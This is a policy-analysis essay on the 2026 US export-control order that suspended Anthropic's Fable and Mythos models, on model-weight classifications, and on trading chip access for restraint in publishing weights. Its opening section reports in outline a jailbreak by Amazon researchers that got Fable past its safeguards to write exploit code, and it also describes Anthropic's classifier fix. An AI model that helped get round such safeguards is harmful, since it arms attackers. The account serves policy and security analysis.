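Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable, which refused most cybersecurity tasks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding weaknesses in important software before attackers did.

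Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then told the government that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded with a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, Anthropic needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Gizmodo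 quotes his warning of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The document was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

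- § 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the letter well. The first concerns listed countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave him some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for a requirement this broad.

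The section of the Act that contains the second provision also sets out an interagency and public notice process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported.

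Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a French engineer working in Boston also counted as a "foreign person". The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) relays the opposing account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who claimed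 that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable.

Anthropic had an obvious stake in its test results, but they are more specific than anything Sacks offered. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

### The easing of 26 June and the lifting of 30 June

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the original order, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who was using the model, because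 it could approve a list of organisations but not Fable's millions of customers.

On the same day, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, OpenAI did so at the government's request and said it did not want the arrangement to become permanent. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer might reasonably have doubted that it could refuse such a request.

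The third letter, on 30 June, lifted the remaining restrictions. Lutnick based the decision on three commitments, listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, pointed out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

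Anthropic described its side of the settlement in more detail. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, so that they can test both before release;
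- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. None of these commitments restricts foreign customers, although the order was legally about foreign access. In practice, Commerce had used the licence requirement to obtain better safeguards and earlier testing.

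Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish technical criteria under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. The November 2026 rule did not include such criteria and left no classification for AI models in place.

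### The letter and ECCN 4E091 compared

| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed a licence | Anyone exporting covered weights | Anthropic |
| What needed a licence | Sending or releasing the weights; hosted use stayed free | Any export or release of two named models, including hosted use by foreigners |
| Criterion | 10^26 training operations, or more if a strong enough open-weight model existed | None stated |
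| Close allies | Exempt if they stored the weights securely | Included |
| Foreign employees | Exempt if permanent staff of an American or allied company | Included until 26 June for Mythos and 30 June for Fable |
| Procedure | Published rule with a comment period | Private letter with immediate effect |

Enforcing 4E091 would have done nothing about the jailbreak. Officials were worried about what a user could get Fable to do over the internet, which 4E091 did not restrict. Nobody had stolen the model's weights or sent them abroad.

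Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that Commerce probably could not have used a classification, because BIS had rescinded the rule that created 4E091, the classification for model weights. But BIS had only announced the rescission. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) noted at the time that 4E091 still existed but BIS was not enforcing it. The larger obstacle was that 4E091 covered weights, which were not what Commerce wanted to control.

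A developer could work out before training whether 4E091 would apply to its model, but it could not know whether it would receive a letter like Anthropic's. The House members asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign user who lost access to Fable could have got the same exploit code from GPT-5.5, or from Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model that the US could not withdraw through a licence requirement.

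The letter had one advantage over the classification, because Commerce could respond to evidence of a particular danger, such as a test of the finished model. Training compute is only a rough measure of danger. But other developers could have learned from the order only if Commerce had stated which test results it considered dangerous.

Allies fared worse under Lutnick's letter than under the Diffusion Rule. The rule had offended Poland and Switzerland by putting them in a second tier, but the letter treated Britain and Canada the same way as China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses abroad lost the models in the middle of their work, usually with no contractual remedy, and that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Sobhan wrote that some European lawmakers called the American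 power a "kill switch".

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

A Fable customer receives answers but not a copy of the model. Whether the EAR cover this service depends on what Commerce thinks crosses the border: the weights, the answers, or access to the running model.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

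When a model answers a user abroad, the answer crosses the border. The EAR define "technology" as information required for the development, production or use of an item. If Fable taught a user in Brazil how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and sending it would be an ordinary export. This argument is plausible for some answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any type of answer, and Mayer Brown noted that he had not identified which controlled items the models were supposed to help produce. Rozenshtein thought a ban on all foreign use could still be justified as a precaution if Anthropic's filters did not work. On that theory, the order's legality depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

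The claim that access is itself an export is the hardest to support. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests it thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

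Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distil a hosted model from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good but not conclusive, since distillation copies a model's abilities without reconstructing its weights, and Commerce could argue that it needs to control the abilities. Even then, distillation takes a very large number of queries, so it might justify limits on heavy users but is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable to summarise a contract.

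In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's more general case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. This supports controlling a model, but it does not show that a person who uses a model has received it.

Anthropic also had a possible defence under § 734.7, which exempts published software and technology. If letting the public use Fable counts as releasing the model, the company could have argued that it had already released Fable to everyone on 9 June. This argument would have been weaker for Mythos, which was never open to the public. Commerce could also have replied that Anthropic had never let anyone copy or pass on either model.

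Treasury's sanctions powers already reach some cloud services sold to Russia, but they would not have been an easy substitute. According to the Harvard Law Review, the underlying statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

The lawsuit that raised the question ended without a ruling on it. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). When BIS restricted rented chips in November, it attached the condition to hardware sent abroad, so it did not have to argue that remote use is an export. Lutnick had no shipment to attach a condition to. Mayer Brown warned that if his reading were correct, any company whose cloud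 software finds security flaws for foreign customers could receive a similar letter.

### What ECCN 4E091 would have covered by late 2026

In January 2025 very few models had reached the 10^26 threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that two publicly available models were above it that April. They forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They projected the total computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023.

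They also expected the number of models added to grow each year. Steady growth from two models in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028 would reach about 36 in November 2026, when BIS repealed the control, so their median forecast implies fewer than 36 by then.

Even if the forecast was accurate, this is not the number of models that would have needed a licence. It includes open-weight models, which 4E091 exempted, and leaves out models that developers kept to themselves. It probably also leaves out many small models distilled from large closed ones, although a distilled model could have inherited the larger model's count of training operations. Kumar and Manning also assumed that the United States would not regulate models trained and offered only in China, but the foreign direct product rule for weights would have covered closed models trained there on American chips.

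The moving threshold would have reduced the number of controlled models, possibly by a lot, because it exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model.

One candidate was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Under BIS's formula of 6 × weights × pieces of data, a model that size would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 6 trillion tokens if it used every weight for every token. Many large models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. At 5%, the figure would be about 120 trillion tokens. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to training compute unless Moonshot also discloses how much text it used and how many weights were active.

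The largest training runs give another rough guide. Kumar and Manning put the largest model of 2023 at 5 × 10^25 operations and cite growth of four to five times a year. If that growth continued, the largest model of 2026 would have taken about 3 to 6 × 10^27 operations, and an open-weight model one year behind would have taken roughly 10^27, ten times the original threshold. The continued growth and the one-year gap are assumptions, and a developer using better methods might have matched the open model with far less computing.

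The table shows how much the result depends on the government's estimate. It compares a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations to one trained with 3 × 10^27.

| Operations needed to match the best open-weight model | Threshold for control | Closed model, 4 × 10^26 | Closed model, 3 × 10^27 | Limit for private fine-tuning of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled | 2.5 × 10^25 |
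| 10^27 | 10^27 | Free | Controlled | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | Free | Free | 10^27 |

Tests of Kimi K3 make the last row look unlikely. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to cross, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser component. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none. The testers had turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less help from them. These results cover only cyberattacks, whereas BIS planned to use a combination of general benchmarks.

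If the gap on those benchmarks was similar, 4E091 would probably still have covered the newest closed models at the end of 2026, while many from 2024 and 2025 might have become free to export. Fable and Mythos would probably have been among the controlled models, though Anthropic did not say in its two statements on the order how many operations it used to train them.

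## Whether access to chips can buy restraint in releasing weights

Neither ECCN 4E091 nor the June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave the United States any power over a foreign developer that wanted to publish its weights. The United States might still be able to persuade such a developer not to publish. American and allied companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and their governments could offer those chips on condition that the recipient keeps dangerous models private.

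### Proposals for conditional access

Carnegie Endowment (2024) arranges American options for AI exports on a spectrum. At one end, a "strategy of control" would limit the most advanced technology to a small club of allies. Conditional access is looser, because any country that accepts the terms can have the chips.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposed an agreement of this kind, open to most states. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. The shared benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulation, and could include subsidised access to models, reserved computing power or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe thought the threat would work because the United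 States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

Under this plan, developers would test models for dangerous capabilities, and states would set rules on "whether and how" a dangerous model may be deployed. These rules would have to specify whether a developer may publish the weights. Each state would set its own policy for models that pass the tests.

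*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Other states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. Unlike a threat to withhold chips, the import ban would put pressure even on a country that makes its own chips, as China does.

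CNAS (2025) recommended a narrower arrangement in July 2025. The United States would keep building data centres with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking it in computing power. It would also help other countries get useful AI applications, so that fewer would want large training clusters of their own.

In most of these plans, the supplier bargains with a state, which must then control its developers. O'Keefe acknowledged that this works best when private companies build the most advanced models and governments regulate them in good faith. A government has less reason to regulate in good faith if it funds a national model or wants a national champion to succeed.

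### The nuclear comparison

O'Keefe named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or fuel there. The partner must accept international inspection, promise not to make explosives from what it receives, and ask permission before enriching or reprocessing the material. If the partner tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

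The closest parallel to a promise not to publish weights is the UAE's 2009 agreement to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. This was a fairly small sacrifice, because the country could buy reactor fuel on the world market. A developer that gives up open release, by contrast, may lose its main way of attracting users.

India's case shows that either side can abandon such a bargain. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States responded with a 1978 law that required customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. It then stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station, which it had agreed in 1963 to do for 30 years. France supplied the fuel instead.

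AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries and still signed arms control agreements. The equivalent for chips would be for the United States and China to compete for customers while agreeing on what to ask of them. China would have to want the same limits, but its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

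O'Keefe conceded that the comparison with enriched uranium is imperfect, because chips have far more harmless uses and nuclear inspection took decades to develop. A supplier might need inspectors to find a hidden centrifuge plant, but not to discover that a developer had published its weights. Publication would be harder to reverse, though, because a supplier can sometimes recover uranium, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer could also let its weights leak and deny having meant to, and the supplier would then have to decide whether to punish what might have been an accident.

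### When a recipient accepts and when it keeps its word

A recipient accepts an offer if the chips are worth more to it than the terms cost plus its best alternative:

value of the chips > cost of the terms + value of the best alternative

The best alternative is whatever the recipient could get without the deal, such as Chinese chips, smuggled chips or rented computers. Having accepted, the recipient keeps its word if it expects to lose more from a breach than it would gain:

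chance of being cut off × value of the supply lost > gain from breaking the terms

The chance that a recipient is cut off for a breach depends on whether the supplier notices it and is willing to give up sales in response. The recipient would lose only chips not yet delivered, minus any it could replace from other sources. Better alternative sources therefore weaken the bargain in two ways, because the recipient has less to gain from the offer and would lose less if it were cut off.

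*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how a laboratory that already has a powerful model chooses a release policy. The laboratory weighs its profit under each policy against the part of the resulting harm that it would bear itself. Because most of the harm falls on other people, a laboratory can profit from a release that makes the world worse off. An offer of chips raises the profit from keeping the model closed.

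### An example with invented numbers

The Indian developer from the earlier examples has trained a strong model and is deciding whether to publish its weights. The United States offers it chips over several years on condition that it does not publish them. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. The chips are worth 500 to the developer, beyond their price. Publishing would bring it 200, through customers for its support services, government funding and reputation. Without the deal, it could get chips worth 150 from other sources.

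It accepts, because 500 is more than 200 + 150. Suppose it could replace 30% of any lost supply elsewhere, and there is an 80% chance that the United States would cut it off after a breach. The table shows whether it keeps its promise, assuming publishing is still worth 200 at each point.

| Chips already delivered | Value still to come | Loss if cut off, after replacement | Expected loss (80%) | Gain from publishing | What the developer does |
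|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 375 | 262.5 | 210 | 200 | Keeps its promise |
| Half | 250 | 175 | 140 | 200 | Publishes |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | Publishes |

The developer would break the deal halfway through, even though it accepted in good faith. The supplier can prevent this by delivering the chips slowly, or by offering a new generation of chips before the last delivery, so that the developer always has something to lose. The supplier could also ask for a one-year delay in publication instead of a permanent ban. Most models lose their value within a year or two as better ones appear, so the developer would give up less by agreeing to the delay.

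The developer also has to trust the United States to keep its offer. Suppose the United States might withdraw the offer after a year, before any chips arrive. By then the developer could get only 75 from other sources and 50 from publishing an ageing model, for a total of 125. If it thinks there is an even chance of withdrawal, accepting is worth 312.5 on average (half of 500 plus half of 125), while refusing is worth 350. It would accept only if it thought the offer more than 60% likely to hold.

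The threat of withholding chips is also weaker if the developer doubts that the supplier will deliver them. If the developer has received a quarter of the chips and thinks the rest are only 60% likely to arrive, its expected loss from a breach falls from 210 to 126, and it publishes the weights.

### Hardware that could enforce the terms

The developer in the example publishes halfway through partly because it can keep the chips it already has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that would stop working unless their rules were followed. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. This processor could require a software update every three months, for example, and block the chip if the update didn't arrive.

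With such chips, a developer that published its weights after half the deliveries would lose up to 350 (500 minus the 150 it could get elsewhere). At an 80% chance of being cut off, the expected loss is up to 280, so the developer might keep its promise. The processor could also encrypt a model's weights before they left the chip, so that only approved chips could read them. This would deal with the deliberate leak, as long as the developer trained and ran the model only on such chips.

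Fewer buyers would want chips that a foreign government could switch off, and those buyers would value the offer less. But Petrie and colleagues suggest that the same hardware could also bind the supplier, by giving another state permanent, private use of a closed model on chips in its own buildings without letting it copy or alter the model. Many governments and companies want open weights because nobody can withdraw them, and this arrangement would give them much of that security without publishing the weights.

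None of this exists yet at the necessary standard. Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. He cites an estimate that a way to count operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work had started when he published in April 2026, chips with this feature would have become common between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that by then chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to impose the design.

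### What restraint would be worth to the supplier

The supplier also has to consider what it gains from restraint. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Commey's baseline assumes that state agencies and other capable attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain software, after about 1.43 years.

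On the same assumptions, about 39% of the capable attackers would still lack a substitute after one year, compared with about 50% of the defenders. If the model were equally useful to everyone, publishing it would help defenders more than capable attackers. It would help casual attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get a comparable model. Withholding the weights therefore protects mainly against casual attackers, and defenders bear part of the loss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm casual attackers could do, which Commey's model takes as an input.

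Other developers' releases matter as much. In Commey's model, the rates at which different sources supply a substitute add up. Suppose four laboratories plan to publish equally good models, and each alone would take four years on average. The first release would then come after one year on average. If one laboratory holds back, the average wait rises to 16 months. It rises to two years if two hold back and to four years if three do. The third laboratory's restraint adds two years, compared with four months for the first. A supplier that can reach only one or two of the main publishers therefore gets little delay in return for its chips.

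The people who would have used the published weights have no part in the deal. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer graphics processors. For many other countries, a downloaded model is the most practical route to AI they control. He argues that restriction without a supervised alternative drives people to smuggled hardware and unmonitored services. His clearest evidence, an American case over at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, concerns hardware and so supports his claim about weights only indirectly. But it strengthens the argument for O'Keefe's shared benefits, which would need to reach these users as well as the governments that sign.

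### The Diffusion Rule as a bargain

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) did not make access to chips conditional on restraint in releasing weights, although BIS described the rule as offering access in return for safety and security measures. The statements that BIS required from small and allied buyers did not mention publishing weights, and the promises required of approved data-centre companies exempted open release.

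The text left BIS some room to ask for more, because the exemption covered only the promises on that list. BIS could perhaps have asked for limits on open releases as an extra requirement for a national validated end user, or as one of the unspecified assurances for a doubled allocation. But it probably didn't plan to, since it had just judged open weights to be worth their risks.

One term would have affected open developers before they released anything. An approved company needed permission to train a model outside Tier 1 if the model was covered by ECCN 4E091, and this included models intended for publication, because they are still unpublished during training. The Indian developer would therefore have had trouble training its model in an approved data centre in Mumbai. If it had trained the model elsewhere, no term on chip access would have stopped it from publishing.

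The terms were also poorly suited to restraining the release of weights because they bound exporters, chip owners and, through assurances, governments. A developer that rented its computers usually signed nothing. The French company Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, could have bought unlimited chips without promising anything about publication, because France was in Tier 1.

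Chinese laboratories, which published some of the strongest open weights, received no offer because of the presumption of denial, so they had no licensed supply to lose by publishing. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the same month BIS issued the rule. Gomes takes this as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent capable open models. The release also suggests that Chinese laboratories could already do fairly well without a deal, although their large orders for Nvidia's H20 show that they still valued American chips highly.

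The offer to Tier 2 companies was real but lasted only four months. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company had spent that time removing Huawei equipment and hiring an assessor to qualify for approved status. In May, competitors that had done nothing could buy the same chips without a licence. In November 2026, BIS required licences for Malaysia again and abolished the approved status. A company that saw this would reasonably wait before meeting the next set of American conditions.

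A new administration can change any regulation, and BIS could drop the Diffusion Rule without Congress. A treaty, a statute or a long-term supply contract with compensation for cancellation would have been harder to withdraw and therefore more credible. Even these can fail, as India found when the United States stopped supplying fuel for its Tarapur reactors despite a 1963 agreement to do so.

### Microsoft and G42

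The United States had already made a similar trade in 2024, over equipment rather than weights. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati technology group that later received chips under the Gulf agreements. Microsoft got a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), the Financial Times reported that the investment had "required negotiation" with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure.

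CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* reports, citing the New York Times, that the other terms let Microsoft audit how G42 used its technology and required G42 to ask permission before sharing it with others. Microsoft (2024) described a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a contract between the two companies that they drew up in close consultation with both governments.

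It is unclear how much G42 gave up. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China* reported that G42 had agreed with Washington to end any cooperation with China. But G42 said its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). If so, the deal mostly formalised a decision it had already made. In June 2024 the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra, quoted in Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*, still described G42 as having worked "very closely with Huawei". Both accounts could be true if G42 had stopped making new deals but kept its old equipment. Bloomberg, cited by SiliconANGLE, reported that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China, so American pressure had begun before Microsoft's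 investment.

Microsoft was in a good position to check on G42, but as an investor and supplier, it would lose money if the partnership ended. Chhabra said the White House was monitoring the rollout of AI systems. None of the press accounts from 2024 reports the result of an audit or an independent count of the Huawei equipment G42 removed.

The trade fits both conditions fairly well. G42 gained capital, cloud services and better prospects of getting American chips, and Microsoft replaced much of what G42 lost by dropping Huawei. The threat was credible because Washington could refuse licences for the UAE at any time. But G42 waited 19 months, until November 2025, for approval of its first large chip purchase of its own. By then a new administration had added demands for investment in the United States, so it is hard to tell how much the removal of Huawei equipment contributed to the approval.

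A promise about weights would be harder to obtain. An auditor can look for Huawei servers in a data centre, and G42 could have bought new ones if the Americans had not kept their side of the deal. A developer that has published its weights cannot take them back if its chip supplier objects. G42 had published the weights of Jais, an Arabic-language model, in 2023, and the reported terms of the deal do not mention such releases.

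### Whether the method failed or nobody tried it

On one reading, the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule shows that conditional access does not work. Friendly governments and American suppliers objected to the rule, and the Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations began. If the United States could not sustain an offer that required only guards, audits and the removal of Chinese equipment, it would struggle to sustain one that required developers to give up something more valuable.

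On the other reading, nobody tried the method, at least for weights. BIS never asked anyone to refrain from publishing a model in return for chips, and it offered nothing to the Chinese laboratories whose restraint would have mattered most. It never enforced even the terms it did set.

The second reading is right about open release, because the bargain never asked for restraint there and so cannot have failed to secure it. The first is right about the supplier. The withdrawal showed that an American offer of chips can disappear within months, and any developer would now take that into account. In the invented example, that risk alone made the developer refuse.

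A serious attempt would also struggle because the developers that would accept are mostly not the ones whose restraint is valuable. Most developers in Tier 2 countries need American chips, but few can train a model that would be dangerous to publish. Open-weight developers in the United States and allied countries can already buy chips freely, and their governments could regulate them directly. Chinese laboratories have strong models and want more computing power, but they would need their government's consent. The Chinese government has reportedly steered buyers towards domestic chips, so it might not let laboratories accept American terms on what they may publish.

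The November 2026 rule may have made it easier to design an offer to these laboratories. Because foreign data centres now need a licence to rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, BIS could approve a rental on condition that the laboratory delays publishing certain models. Such a condition suits rentals better than chip exports, because the data centre keeps the hardware and can end the laboratory's access the day it publishes. BIS has not announced any such condition.
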